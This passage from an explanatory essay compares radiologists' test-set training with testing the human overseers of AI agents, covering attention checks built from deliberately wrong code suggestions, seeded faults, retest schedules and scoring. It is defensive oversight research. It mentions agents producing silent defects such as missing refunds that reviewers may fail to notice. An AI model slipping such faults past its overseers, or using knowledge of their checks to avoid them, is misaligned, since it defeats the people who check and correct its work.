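Practice on test sets can change how cautious people are. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists found more cancers after a training set with immediate feedback, but they also raised more false alarms. A score based only on cancers found would have hidden the increase in false alarms. In Chen, James and colleagues' 2023 study, readers who used a set designed to reduce needless follow-up examinations recalled fewer women in the next test.

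An Australian study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024), also suggests that some apparent improvement is a change in caution. It followed 41 readers from two years before their first test set to two years after it. The 28 whose cancer detection at work rose had found more cancers in the test than the other 13 (a median of 92.5% against 85%), but had correctly cleared fewer healthy cases (66.5% against 83%). The test's measure of overall skill did not predict who would improve. Readers who improved had also started with lower detection rates, so some may have returned to their usual level after two poor years.

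### Attention checks for programmers

Researchers have begun to try a similar method with programmers. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 55 students an AI tool that suggested one line of code at a time. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong, such as a line that decreased a counter instead of increasing it. These were attention checks that the students did not know about in advance. A student who accepted the wrong line failed the check.

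Students who accepted more suggestions with a single key press tended to fail more checks (a correlation of 0.73). Some of this link is automatic, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will also accept most of the wrong lines. A fairer score would also count how often students rejected good suggestions.

Failing the checks was only weakly related to how well the finished program worked (−0.17). Students could accept a wrong line and fix it later, so an attention check is a better measure of whether someone examined a suggestion than of whether the final work is sound. Students who spent longer on each suggestion failed somewhat fewer checks (−0.26), but their programs did not work better.

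An attention check for the billing overseer could be a permission prompt for a harmless but clearly unauthorised command. It would show whether she reads prompts, but not whether she would notice the missing refunds.

### When to test again

British mammogram readers can take a new test set every six months, and the official *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires a yearly comparison of test results with real-life data. Overseers of AI agents also need tests at fixed intervals, and again whenever the agent changes, because its typical faults may change too.

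A sensible schedule would be a full test twice a year, occasional seeded jobs in between, and a short test whenever the company changes the model or gives the agent new tools or a new kind of work. Overseers should take the short test before they rely on their old habits with the changed agent. These intervals are a judgement, since there is little evidence on how quickly overseers' skills go out of date.

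A test with ten faults can be enough to detect a large drop in the share of faults an overseer finds. If she used to find 80% and finds only 4 of 10 from the new model, the 95% interval for her new rate is about 17% to 69%, all below her old rate. Detecting a drop from 80% to 70% would take a much longer test.

A lower score may also mean that the new test is harder, since silent defects vary widely in difficulty. To make scores comparable, the company could give set A to a random half of its overseers and set B to the rest, then swap the sets at the next test.

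Each short test should contain faults from both the old model and the new one. If most overseers do well on the old model's faults but badly on the new model's, they probably all need practice with the new model. If one person's score falls on both sets of faults while her colleagues' scores hold steady, the cause is more likely her knowledge, workload or motivation.
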